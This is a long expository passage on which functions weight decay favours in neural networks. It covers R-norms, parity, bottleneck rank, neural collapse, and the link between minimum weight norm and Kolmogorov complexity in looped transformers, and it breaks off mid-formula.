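Narrow spikes have a large R-norm. If we shrink a function's width by a factor of ten in every direction and keep its height, its R-norm grows tenfold. For example, with three inputs, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², cut off at radius 1, has an R-norm of about 46, and the same bump squeezed to radius 0.1 has an R-norm of about 463. This is useful because otherwise weight decay could favour a function that fits each training example with its own spike and is zero everywhere else.

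A finite R-norm also requires more smoothness as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)² has an infinite R-norm, because it isn't smooth enough at its edge. With d inputs, (1 − ‖x‖²)^k has a finite R-norm only if k is at least (d + 1)/2.

Functions with straight edges can also have an infinite R-norm. A triangular tent over one input, with height 1 and slopes 1 and −1, has an R-norm of 4, but a pyramid over two inputs that is zero outside its base has an infinite one. This is because a neuron bends along an entire infinite line, while the pyramid's edges end. A network with one hidden layer can approximate the pyramid, but the sum of its squared weights grows without limit as the approximation improves. With a second hidden layer, the sum stays finite.

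### How many neurons the best fit needs

Parhi and Nowak (2020) prove in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* that a network needs only finitely many neurons to reach the smallest penalty. If n training examples with d inputs each do not all lie on one hyperplane, some interpolant with the smallest R-norm has at most n − (d + 1) neurons plus a linear part (including a constant). This is called a representer theorem because it reduces a search over all functions to a search over a finite list of numbers. Ongie and Parhi derive this theorem and its counterparts for other methods from a single framework.

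For networks that are already finite, the reason is linear dependence. Each neuron produces n outputs, one per training example. If the number of neurons plus the d + 1 parameters of the linear part exceeds n, some weighted combination of the neurons and linear terms is zero on every training example, so we can add any multiple of it to the network without changing the fit.

If a small change in one direction raised Σ|aᵢ|, the opposite change would lower it. The penalty is already at its minimum, so neither can happen, and Σ|aᵢ| stays the same. We can keep moving until some neuron's weight reaches zero, then remove that neuron. We can repeat this as long as more than n − (d + 1) neurons remain.

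With 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, 989 neurons are therefore enough, and a wider network can't achieve a smaller penalty. For the four points above, the limit is two neurons, one more than the function with a single kink uses. The theorem guarantees only that at least one minimiser is this small. Others may have infinitely many neurons, as the curve from 1 to 2 shows.

Parhi and Nowak also prove a generalisation bound for binary classifiers. The bound is tighter when the R-norm is smaller, so it is less useful for tasks that require a large R-norm.

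### When many directions are cheaper than one

Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, show that a small R-norm can favour functions that depend on many directions of the input, although many real tasks depend on only a few. Their main example is parity. Each of d inputs is 1 or −1, and the correct output is their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd.

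Parity can be computed from a single direction, because the sum of the inputs determines how many are −1. With four inputs, the possible sums are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the correct outputs are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. A sawtooth function of the sum fits all of them. Functions that vary along only one direction are called ridge functions.

But the sawtooth has to bend a lot. Along a unit vector, neighbouring sums are 2/√d apart and the output changes by 2 between them, so the slope alternates between √d and −√d. It switches d − 1 times, changing by 2√d each time, so the R-norm is 2(d − 1)√d, which grows as d^(3/2).

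No other ridge function does much better. Its direction must give every input some weight, since otherwise flipping an ignored input would change the parity but not the output. Flipping the inputs one at a time leads from the corner with the lowest value along this direction to the corner with the highest. The parity changes with each flip, so the function must rise or fall d times over a distance of at most 2√d. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that such a function has an R-norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2), even if each output may be wrong by up to one half.

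They then construct a function with a smaller R-norm by averaging over many directions (here d is even). The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a list w of d entries, each 1 or −1, as a direction. Consider the inputs x with w·x = 0, which agree with w in exactly half of their entries. Turning w into any of these inputs takes d/2 flips, so they all have the same parity.
2. Build a narrow ridge function that equals this parity where w·x = 0 and is zero at every other input. It needs only one bump, with slope changes of √d, 2√d and √d, so its R-norm is 4√d.
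3. Do the same for all 2^d choices of w and average the results. Each input lies on the bump of the same fraction q of the directions, where q is roughly √(2/(πd)). Every other bump gives zero there, so the average is q times the correct parity.
4. Divide by q. The function now fits every input exactly, with an R-norm of 4√d/q, or about 5d.

The R-norms of the two constructions compare as follows:

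| Inputs | Sawtooth in one direction | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 10 | 57 | 51 |
| 100 | 1,980 | 503 |
| 1,000 | 63,200 | 5,010 |

Averaging works because a single bump has a small R-norm and fits a fairly large share of the inputs, about 8% when d = 100. The sawtooth must also fit the rare inputs with very high or very low sums, and each tooth it adds for them increases the R-norm as much as a tooth in the middle. Ardeshir and colleagues also prove that the R-norm of any function that fits parity grows at least in proportion to d, so averaging is optimal up to a constant factor.

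The average has a smaller R-norm than the sawtooth, although most people would probably call the sawtooth simpler. The sawtooth uses one direction and about d neurons, while the exact average uses a number of neurons that grows as 2^d. (Sampling directions at random gives a close approximation with about d^(3/2) neurons.) Using a single direction doesn't lower the sawtooth's R-norm, because neurons that share a direction add just as much to the penalty as neurons that don't. Weight decay here favours a function that responds to all directions, whereas in deep linear networks it favours functions that respond to few.

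The preference also affects learning. Suppose the training data are n random inputs labelled with their parity, and training finds an interpolant with the smallest R-norm. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that if n grows more slowly than d²/√(log d), then with probability at least one half, every such interpolant has a root-mean-square error close to 1 on new inputs, about the same as always answering 0. By contrast, a learner who knows that the labels are the parity of some unknown subset of the input coordinates can identify the subset from a number of examples proportional to d.

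The proof shows that, with probability at least one half, some function fits all n examples with an R-norm of at most 4n√(ln d)/d. But a function that predicts parity even slightly better than chance needs an R-norm proportional to d. When n is small enough, the first R-norm is smaller, so weight decay selects a function that fits the examples without learning parity. Better optimisation wouldn't help, since the result already assumes that training finds the minimum.

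A number of examples proportional to d³ is enough for the method to work, if its outputs are clipped to between −1 and 1. What happens between roughly d² and d³ examples is not known.

Parity is an extreme case, because its output changes whenever a single input flips. Ardeshir and colleagues also study waves that vary along one direction with a period ρ between about 1/√d and 1. Approximating such a wave with a ridge function requires an R-norm that grows as √d/ρ², while averaging requires only about √d/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors. So averaging helps a lot when the wave oscillates rapidly, but helps little when the period is close to 1.

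## Which functions are cheap for deep nonlinear networks?

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, weight decay penalizes neurons no less when they bend in the same direction, while in a deep linear network it favours functions that respond to few directions. When a network is both deep and nonlinear, weight decay favours functions whose computation can pass through few dimensions, unless doing so makes the function very steep. No general formula gives the penalty for such a function, so theorists rely on special cases, limits and bounds. The penalty also grows with the number of layers, so it is easier to compare the penalty per layer, R(f)/L.

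### Linear layers before one ReLU layer

The simplest way to deepen a network with one hidden layer is to put linear layers in front of its ReLUs. Given enough width, the network can still compute the same functions, because the linear layers multiply out to a single matrix. But weight decay now acts on that matrix as it does on a deep linear network, so it favours low rank. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, work out how this changes the smallest weight decay penalty with which the network can represent a given function.

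A neuron's size, |a|, is the absolute value of its outgoing weight when its incoming weights are scaled to length one. If all the neurons in an L-layer network share a direction and their sizes add up to A, the weight decay penalty per layer is A^(2/L). If they fall into groups with perpendicular directions, each group adds its own A^(2/L). Without linear layers (L = 2), two neurons of size 1 have a penalty of 2 per layer whether or not they share a direction. With one linear layer (L = 3), the penalty is 1.59 if they share a direction and 2 if they are perpendicular, and with eight (L = 10), it is 1.15 and 2.

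One linear layer is enough to reverse the earlier comparison between two ways of computing parity, the sawtooth in one direction and the average over all directions. In that comparison, the average was cheaper for 10 or more inputs. With one linear layer, Ongie and Willett's formulas give these costs per layer:

| Inputs | Sawtooth in one direction | Average over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 30 |
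| 100 | 158 | 293 |
| 1,000 | 1,590 | 2,930 |

The sawtooth's cost is what it was without the linear layer, raised to the power 2/3. The average gets the same reduction, but its neurons spread evenly over all d dimensions, which multiplies its cost by d^(1/3). (The table compares only these two functions. Some other function that merely fits a small training set could still be cheaper than both.)

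The extra linear layer also changes predictions away from the training data. Suppose the training inputs lie on two rays from the origin, 120° apart, and each label is the input's distance from the origin. One solution uses two neurons of size 1, each facing along one ray. Another uses two neurons facing in opposite directions, parallel to the line that joins points at equal distances on the two rays. Each ray is 30° away from this direction, so these neurons need size 1.15 to fit the labels. Without a linear layer, the first solution has the smaller weight penalty per layer, 2 against 2.31. With one linear layer, the second has the smaller penalty per layer, 1.75 against 1.95. Halfway between the rays, at distance 1 from the origin, the first solution predicts 1, while the second predicts 0 because it is constant in the direction perpendicular to its neurons.

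If the training inputs all lie in a subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, the fit with the smallest weight penalty does not vary in any perpendicular direction, even without linear layers. Weights on those directions add to the penalty without improving the fit. Linear layers make a difference when the inputs fill the whole space but a few directions are enough to predict the labels.

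Weight decay doesn't always favour the fewest directions. In one of Ongie and Willett's examples, the solution along a single line has a lower weight-decay penalty when the rays are 99° apart, but not when they are 94° apart. At 94°, the neurons on the single line must be 37% larger than neurons that point along the rays. A badly chosen line can also put points with very different labels next to each other, so the function needs many extra bends.

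Ongie and Willett also trained networks of this kind with weight decay until they fitted the training points almost exactly, and plotted three of the learned functions as surfaces. Their theory predicts that with more linear layers, the learned function varies less in directions perpendicular to the few that a simple fit needs. They present the plots as numerical evidence, but three surfaces can only illustrate the prediction.

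### ReLUs in every layer

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, studies networks with a ReLU after every hidden layer and asks what happens to the cost per layer as the depth grows. The upper bound comes from building a network. Suppose that k numbers, computed from the input, contain everything needed to produce the output. Then a deep network can work in three stages:

1. The first few layers compute the k numbers. As long as the inputs are bounded, biases can shift these numbers so that they are all positive.
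2. The middle layers copy them. ReLUs leave positive numbers unchanged, so each middle layer only needs a k × k identity matrix, whose squared entries add up to k.
3. The last few layers compute the output from the k numbers.

The first and last stages add a fixed amount to the penalty at any depth. Every extra layer can go in the middle, where it adds k. The penalty per layer of this network therefore approaches k as L grows. Carrying the numbers at a smaller scale wouldn't lower the penalty. A layer that halves them adds k/4, but a later layer must double them again, which adds 4k, so the two layers add 4.25k instead of 2k.

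The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the input into k numbers, h turns those numbers into the output, and both g and h are continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces.

The lower bound comes from looking at the network near a single input. Each ReLU there is either on or off, so the network is locally linear. The matrix of its slopes, called the Jacobian, is the product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero. The formula for deep linear networks then shows that the cost per layer is at least Σσᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian. As L grows, this sum approaches the Jacobian's rank. The largest rank found at any input is the function's Jacobian rank, and so

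Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank.

For many functions, the two ranks are equal and the limit is known exactly. These include every linear map, even with invertible piecewise linear functions before and after it. But the ranks can differ, for example when the inputs lie on a circle and the network has to return them unchanged. The Jacobian rank is then 1, because near any point the input can only move along the circle. The bottleneck rank is 2, because any continuous function that maps each point of the circle to a single number gives two different points the same number, and no later layer can separate them.

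The same gap can appear when the inputs fill a plane. One example is the function that replaces both coordinates with the smaller of their absolute values but keeps their signs, so that (3, −1) becomes (1, −1). Near a typical input, only one coordinate affects the output, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The outputs form a cross of two diagonal lines, and a single number can't label the points of a cross continuously without repeats, so the bottleneck rank is 2. For this function, the theorem shows only that the limit is at least 1 and at most 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

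### Low dimension against regularity

In a linear network, a matrix whose rank is too low usually can't fit the data, but a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set, provided no input appears with two different outputs. It gives each training input its own position on a line and then maps those positions to the right outputs. With enough layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that fits the data is therefore little more than 1 per layer, even if the function that generated the data has rank 10.

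Such a fit has to be very irregular. If the correct outputs fill a k-dimensional region, a rank-one function must visit all N of them along a single path. The shortest such path grows in length as N^(1 − 1/k), so somewhere the function must be steep. Jacot later worked out how weight decay weighs this steepness against dimension, by expanding the cost for large L:

R(f) ≈ L·R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f).

Here R⁽⁰⁾ acts as a rank and is the limit of the cost per layer as depth grows, while R⁽¹⁾ measures irregularity. In a linear network, σ^(2/L) is approximately 1 + (2/L)·ln σ for each nonzero singular value σ, so R⁽¹⁾ is twice the logarithm of the product of these values. For ten layers and singular values 4 and 1, the approximation gives a cost of 22.8, and the exact cost is 23.2. In a nonlinear network, R⁽¹⁾ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values,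 at any input where the Jacobian's rank equals R⁽⁰⁾. R⁽¹⁾ can also measure curvature. For instance, the identity function generally has a higher R⁽¹⁾ when its inputs lie on a curved surface than when they lie on a flat one.

Only the rank term grows with the depth L, so weight decay favours low rank over regularity more strongly in deeper networks. Suppose one fit has rank 2 and R⁽¹⁾ = 5, and another has rank 1 and R⁽¹⁾ = 30. With 10 layers, L × rank + R⁽¹⁾ is 25 for the first and 40 for the second, so weight decay favours the rank-2 fit. With 40 layers, the totals are 85 and 70, so it favours the rank-1 fit. The totals are equal at 25 layers.

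More data increases the penalty on a rank-one fit, but only slowly. If the true rank is 2, Jacot's lower bound on the rank-one fit's R⁽¹⁾ grows as ln N. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises the bound by about 7, which increases the depth at which the rank-one fit starts to have the lower penalty by about seven layers. For the penalty alone to rule out rank-one fits in a very deep network, the number of examples may have to be exponential in the depth.

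At moderate depth, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights can have the right rank, and experiments are consistent with this. Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples from a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The activations in the middle layers had approximately rank 4, and the ReLUs there changed almost nothing, as in the three-stage construction. The squared weights summed to about 6 per layer, and the first and last stages would account for the excess over 4.

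In a second experiment, Jacot varied the depth on a task of rank 2. Deeper networks learned functions of lower rank, and over each range of depths where the rank stayed the same, each extra layer raised the penalty by about that rank. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights shrank to zero. The decay coefficient was the same at every depth, so the total penalty for even a rank-1 function kept rising with depth, while the penalty for the zero function is zero.

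Jacot often saw networks overestimate the rank, but never saw one fit the data with too low a rank, even at depths where such a fit would have the smallest weight norm. This may be because these fits are so steep that small changes to the weights change the outputs a lot, which prevents gradient descent with an ordinary learning rate from converging to them.

Low bottleneck rank often corresponds to a symmetry, because a network doesn't have to represent differences between inputs that don't affect the output. Jacot tested this by training a network to take a point in a high-dimensional space and predict how a certain loss would fall during training from that point. Apart from a little noise, the answer depended only on the point's position along a fixed axis and its distance from that axis. A 25-layer network learned a two-dimensional bottleneck, and the activations in its second hidden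 layer were already nearly the same for points that differed only by a rotation around the axis.

If the rank is too low, the network treats inputs as equivalent when they are not. A preference for few dimensions therefore helps only when the differences it removes don't matter to the task.

Low rank also affects how a classifier divides its inputs. If its bottleneck rank is one, the classes lie along a line, so three of them can never meet at a point. Jacot trained classifiers on four S-shaped clusters in a plane. Three classes met at some points with two layers, but at none with nine. Turning off weight decay made little difference, probably because the classification loss alone has a similar effect on the weights.

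### Attraction and repulsion

*Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (Jacot, Hongler and colleagues, 2022) explains how individual hidden layers lose dimensions. It describes the network by its activations on the training examples instead of its weights. Once the activations of two neighbouring layers are fixed, the weight matrix between them can be chosen as the one with the smallest L2 norm that maps the first layer's activations to the second's. The whole penalty then becomes a sum of terms, each depending on the activations of two neighbouring layers.

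Each hidden layer's activations affect how large the weights before and after it must be. Smaller activations need smaller weights to produce them, which pulls the activations towards zero and so towards each other. But the next layer can use smaller weights if the activations are large, which pushes them apart. For example, a linear network that turns an input of 1 into an output of 16 through one hidden value h has weights h and 16/h. The sum of their squares, h² + (16/h)², is 257 at both h = 1 and h = 16, with a minimum of 32 at h = 4.

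With several dimensions, the repulsion acts only on differences that later layers use. If two examples differ in a way that doesn't affect the output, weight decay removes the difference. Jacot and colleagues trained a three-layer network on images of the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9. In both hidden layers, the images formed clusters by digit. The neurons lined up along three rays. Neurons on the same ray had proportional activations, so a single neuron could replace them.

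They also prove that, with N training examples, N(N + 1) neurons per hidden layer are enough to reach the smallest penalty at any depth. The penalty depends only on N(N + 1) numbers, which measure how similar each pair of examples is before and after the ReLUs, so any neurons beyond that many are redundant. Ongie and Parhi show that slightly fewer neurons, N², are enough when the penalty leaves out the biases.

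Some datasets come close to needing this many neurons. Jacot and colleagues construct one in which the examples form two equal halves. In the one-hidden-layer network with the smallest weight norm, no neuron can respond to two examples from the same half, and each pair with one example from each half needs its own neuron. That gives N²/4 neurons, or 2,500 for 100 examples. Ordinary data seem to need far fewer. On 1,000 images of digits, the lowest loss they reached stopped improving at a width of about 10, far below the limit of about a million.

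### Is neural collapse the cheapest arrangement?

Classifiers trained for a long time often show a pattern called neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, all examples of a class end up at nearly the same point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. Attraction can explain why each class shrinks to a point, since differences within a class don't affect the answer. But arranging the points at equal angles takes many dimensions (nine for ten classes), and a deep network can have a lower weight decay penalty if it uses fewer.

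A linear example makes the comparison exact. Suppose the input simply states which of ten classes an example belongs to, and the network must give the correct class a score at least 1 higher than any other. The arrangement with equal angles does this with nine singular values of 1. The network could instead place the ten classes evenly around a circle, which takes only two singular values. But neighbouring classes on the circle are close together, so both singular values must be about 26 to separate their scores. The formula for deep linear networks gives these total costs:

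| Layers | Equal angles | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 105 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 |
| 4 | 36 | 41 |
| 5 | 45 | 37 |
| 10 | 90 | 38 |

With up to four layers, placing the classes at equal angles to one another gives a lower weight decay penalty than placing them on a circle. From five layers on, the circle gives the lower penalty, so neural collapse no longer minimizes it. Each class still occupies a single point on the circle, so this arrangement differs from neural collapse only in the angles between classes.

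ReLUs between the layers would change these numbers, but Jacot's construction can still carry a circle through the network with a penalty of about 2 per layer, compared with about 9 for nine independent dimensions. A nonlinear network can also carry the classes through a few dimensions and spread them out just before the end, so that they reach equal angles in the last hidden layer. This adds only a fixed amount to the penalty. The low-rank preference therefore conflicts with equal angles only if they persist through many layers.

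### Adding a layer

Jacot's results are most informative when the depth L is large. Ongie and Parhi instead study the functions that networks of a fixed depth can compute or approach with a bounded penalty. They leave out the biases, and their penalty is the average squared norm per layer.

A function with a finite penalty at one depth also has a finite penalty at every greater depth, because a network can pass each output t through an extra layer as max(0, t) − max(0, −t). The new penalty is at most twice the old one plus 2 for each output. For networks with at least two inputs and one output, some functions, such as the earlier pyramid, have a finite penalty with three layers but not with two.

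Three layers are enough to compute any continuous function of up to 11 inputs that is made of finitely many linear pieces. For these functions, depth beyond three layers changes how large the penalty is, but not whether it is finite. With more inputs, no one has found a function of this kind that needs more than three layers, but no one knows whether one exists.

### Averages can be expensive

Ongie and Parhi also show that doubling a function's output multiplies its cost per layer by only 2^(2/L), because each layer can supply part of the increase. Raising the cost per layer to the power L/2 gives a quantity that doubles when the function does. They also show that the cost of f + g is at most the sum of the costs of f and g, since a network can compute both functions side by side and add the results.

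These two properties, together with a cost of zero for constant functions, make the cost per layer, raised to the power L/2, a quasi-seminorm. With an ordinary seminorm, the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. A quasi-seminorm lets it be larger by up to a constant factor, which here is at most 2^(L/2 − 1), or 1 for two layers, 2 for four and 16 for ten. If we also count the function's value at one fixed input, the functions with finite cost form a quasi-Banach space, meaning that a sequence of such functions whose members get ever closer to each other always has a limit in the same space.

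The factor matters because it allows the average of two functions to have a higher cost than either. The unit ball is the set of functions whose cost per layer is at most 1. With two layers, the ball is convex, so it contains the average of any two of its functions. Convexity fails with more than two layers if there are at least two input dimensions and two output dimensions, and the inputs fill some region of the space.

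For example, consider the functions (x₁, 0) and (0, x₂) of the inputs x₁ and x₂ on a bounded region. Each carries one number through the network and has a weight penalty of 1 per layer. Their average is (x₁/2, x₂/2), which has two singular values of 1/2, so its penalty per layer is 2·(1/2)^(2/L), where L is the number of layers. This is 1 with two layers, 1.41 with four and 1.74 with ten, and it approaches 2 as depth increases. In a deep network, halving the outputs reduces the penalty very little, while carrying a second number nearly doubles it.

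In a network with one hidden layer, if two functions fit the data equally well with the lowest possible penalty, every blend of them does too. In a deeper network, a blend still fits the data but may have a much higher penalty than either function. Weight decay can therefore favour either of two very different functions over any blend of them, as it did with the two ways of completing the film ratings.

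## Does a small weight norm mean a short program?

Rank, bending and dimension are geometric measures of simplicity. Computer scientists more often measure a function's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, which can give very different results. Parity, for example, takes only a line or two of code, but a network with one hidden layer needs a large weight norm to compute it. If a network can apply the same weights repeatedly, though, the smallest norm it needs to compute a very complex function depends almost entirely on the length of the function's shortest program.

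### Programs and circuits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For a string, it is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

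K depends on the programming language, since translating between two languages adds the length of an interpreter. This length is the same for every program, so it hardly matters when the shortest program has a billion bits, but when programs are short it can change which of two functions has the shorter one. No algorithm can compute K for every function.

Ray Solomonoff proposed learning by finding the shortest program that fits the data. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2026) instead uses circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that computes a function. A circuit has no loops, so repeating a step a million times takes about a million copies of its gates, while a program only has to contain the step once. Circuit size can therefore be much larger than program length when a short program runs for a long time. We can at least find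 the smallest circuit by trying all circuits in order of size, although no known method is much faster.

### The smallest norm of a looped transformer

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates weight norm to program length for looped transformers. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. Its attention layers copy information between positions, and a small ReLU network then processes each position separately. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. After each pass, Musat's version adds a blank position as extra memory and can also output a symbol or halt.

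The theorem assumes constant precision, which means that every weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ and lies between fixed limits −M and M. A weight of δ or −δ adds δ² to the squared norm, so we can call δ² one unit. Musat proves that

min ‖θ‖²/δ² ~ K(f)/log₂K(f),

where the minimum is over all looped transformers that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same result holds for the sum of absolute weights, or of any higher power, if we change the unit to match.

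Every nonzero weight adds at least one unit to the squared norm, and the smallest-norm networks for complex functions consist mostly of weights of size δ. The squared norm is therefore roughly the number of nonzero weights. A weight's value can hold only a few bits because few values are allowed, but its position can hold many more. Suppose a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has 1,000 nonzero entries, all equal to δ. There are about 2^11,400 ways to place them, so the positions hold about 11.4 bits per entry even though the values hold none.

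One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If N is the squared norm in units, the network has at most N nonzero weights, and we can describe it as follows:

1. Delete every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, since it always outputs zero. At most about N neurons remain, so no weight matrix needs more than about N rows or columns.
2. For each row of each matrix, write down how many nonzero entries it has. This takes a number of bits proportional to N.
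3. For each nonzero entry, write down its column, which takes about log₂N bits.
4. Write down the values of the nonzero entries, which again takes a number of bits proportional to N.

The description, including a fixed program that can simulate any such network, has about N·log₂N bits. The shortest program can't be longer than this, so N must be at least about K/log₂K. The proof counts the entries in each row because writing down both the row and the column of every entry would take 2·log₂N bits per weight, and the bounds from the two halves of the proof would no longer match.

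The other half turns a program of n bits into a network with three parts:

1. A square matrix stores the program in its pattern of zeros. Its nonzero entries all equal δ, and for very large n each of them holds nearly log₂n bits, so about n/log₂n of them are enough.
2. A reader goes through the matrix one entry per pass, using one counter for the row and one for the column. For entry W in row i, a neuron computes max(0, W + δrᵢ − δ), where rᵢ is 1 if the counter is at row i and 0 otherwise. In the selected row the result is W, and in every other row it is zero. The number of weights in the reader is proportional to the width of the matrix, which becomes negligible as n grows.
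3. An interpreter writes the program into the network's memory and runs it, one step per pass. The memory gains a position with every pass, and the interpreter moves by at most one position, so it never runs out of space. The interpreter has the same size for every program.

### A program of a million bits

If the shortest program for a function has K = 1,000,000 bits, then log₂K is about 19.9 and K/log₂K is about 50,000 units. For δ = 1, this corresponds to a weight norm of about 224.

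The theorem guarantees this figure only in the limit, and a million bits is far from it. Musat's formula for the storage matrix gives about 375,000 nonzero weights at this size. With δ = 1, choosing the width of the matrix more carefully reduces the total, including the reader, to about 160,000, which is still three times the limiting value. A smaller δ makes the gap larger, because the counters use weights of size 1. With δ = 0.1, each of these weights adds 100 units, and the reader alone adds about two million. Even for a program of a trillion bits, Musat's formula for the matrix gives more than twice K/log₂K.

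The theorem also doesn't rank functions whose programs have similar lengths. If one function needs 1,000,000 bits and another needs 1,010,000, their limiting norms differ by about 1%, which is much less than the possible error. The theorem gives no ranking for the small functions in the earlier examples, such as 6x and 6·max(0, x).

### Running time, precision and training

Weight decay doesn't penalise running time in a looped network, because the weights are the same however many times the network applies them. Musat's construction takes advantage of this, using about six million passes to read a million-bit program before running it. A program that plays chess by checking every possible continuation would be short, so a looped network could run it with a small norm, although it wouldn't finish in any realistic time. The lack of a penalty on running time could favour learned search and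 goals that are quick to state but hard to achieve. In a network without loops, each further step needs its own layer, so longer computations need more weights. Musat leaves networks with a time limit as an open problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers and a single pass. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering do reuse their weights, and Musat cites proofs that this also lets a transformer run any program. He expects the theorem to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program with constant-precision weights.

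Fixed precision is essential too. Without it, the digits of a single weight between 0 and 1 could encode an arbitrarily long program, so a small norm wouldn't limit how much information a network contains. Real training uses limited precision, but the values it can represent aren't evenly spaced like Musat's. Some number formats can represent nonzero values around 10⁻³⁸, which add almost nothing to the norm, so the norm no longer measures how many weights are nonzero.

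The theorem also describes only the network with the smallest norm, which no training method can always find. A method that did would estimate Kolmogorov complexity well for every string, which is impossible. Musat doesn't analyse what gradient descent finds instead.

### The strength of the penalty

Musat also compares weight decay with an ideal compressor, which would choose the function f that minimises K(f) plus the number of bits needed to describe the data given f. Weight decay replaces K(f) with λ times the squared norm. Musat proves that, for very complex tasks, weight decay selects a function with nearly the shortest total description if λ is about log₂C, where C is the length of that shortest description.

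Nobody knows C in advance, but a rough guess is enough. If C is 1 million bits, λ should be about 20 bits per unit, and overestimating C tenfold raises λ only to about 23. But practitioners have no particular reason to choose a λ near this value. The guarantee also covers only the total length, so weight decay might reach nearly the same length with a different function.

A small norm also limits the error on new data. If a network fits all n training examples and always halts, then with high probability its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most about N·log₂N/n, plus smaller terms, where N is again the squared norm in units. For N = 50,000, the bound needs at least 7.8 million examples to guarantee an error rate below 10%. The number of weights doesn't affect the bound. But the bound doesn't guarantee that a network with a small norm can fit the data, and such a network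 may not exist if the true rule needs a very long program.

### Random small weights

If networks with random small weights tended to compute functions with short programs, we might expect training to find such functions even without reaching the smallest norm. Musat notes that earlier work found evidence of this tendency in networks without loops, but his own results for looped transformers are partly negative.

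Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm approaches zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network outputs nothing, because an output requires some neuron to have both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight to the part that produces symbols. When a huge network has only a few nonzero weights, two of them almost never connect to the same neuron in this way. With an average of 100 nonzero weights among a billion, the probability of any output is at most about 1 in 50,000.

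Giving each function a probability that shrinks exponentially with its smallest squared norm also fails, because the probabilities add up to infinity. The number of functions whose smallest squared norm is N grows roughly as 2^(N·log₂N), faster than any such probability shrinks. It remains open whether networks in the first case, where the number of nonzero weights keeps growing, still favour short programs in some useful way.

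Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, studies the question using Bayesian learning, which averages over many weight settings instead of choosing the one with the smallest norm. He derives an upper bound on its prediction error that also covers data unlike the training data, and connects the bound to the theory of program length.

### When a correct network isn't the cheapest

Experiments with recurrent networks, which also reuse their weights at every step, show that weight decay and a preference for short programs can favour different networks on small tasks. One such task uses strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), all of which a very short program can describe. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, show on a simple language that the correct network is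 not an optimum of the training objective when the penalty is on squared or absolute weights, but is one when the penalty is on description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, could have implemented the correct solution with only its weights changed.

These results don't contradict Musat's theorem, which concerns very complex functions and weights with fixed limits. Without such limits, large weights can make the two penalties diverge. A weight of 1,000 adds a million times as much to the squared norm as a weight of 1, but writing it down takes only about ten bits.

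Penalising description length directly can work well. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) obtained small networks for several such languages and for addition, and proved that these networks give the right answer for inputs of any length. But such networks are hard to find. The same approach failed on a language with two kinds of nested brackets because the search didn't find a good enough network.

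### Jacot's bounds on circuit size

For networks without loops, circuit size is a more natural measure than program length. Jacot studies functions with real-valued outputs, which a circuit can usually only approximate, so he asks how fast the smallest circuit grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. If its size is at most c·ε^(−γ) for some constant c, then γ measures how hard the function is. For γ = 3, halving the error makes the circuit up to eight times larger.

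Jacot's theory focuses on functions with γ above 2, which he calls "harder than Monte Carlo". Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples, and reducing their error to ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how slowly their test error falls with more data.

When γ is above 2, the average of many functions isn't much harder to compute than the functions themselves. Suppose 1,000 functions each need a circuit of size S for a given error. Computing them all separately and then averaging would take about 1,000 of these circuits. Jacot proves that a circuit of size S times a constant is enough, where the constant doesn't depend on the number of functions.

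The proof approximates a large random sample of the functions coarsely, which takes only small circuits, and then adds finer and finer corrections. Each correction is about half as large as the one before, so it needs a smaller sample. The finest corrections need the largest circuits, but the number of these circuits stays fixed as ε shrinks. For γ above 2, these circuits make up most of the total size.

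The set of functions with small circuits is therefore convex, up to a constant factor. Convexity often makes it possible to find a minimum by gradual improvement, which could help with the otherwise very hard search for small circuits. Ordinary weight decay loses convexity in deep networks, so Jacot uses a different penalty for residual networks. In a simplified form, it is

R_lin(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ|·‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖,

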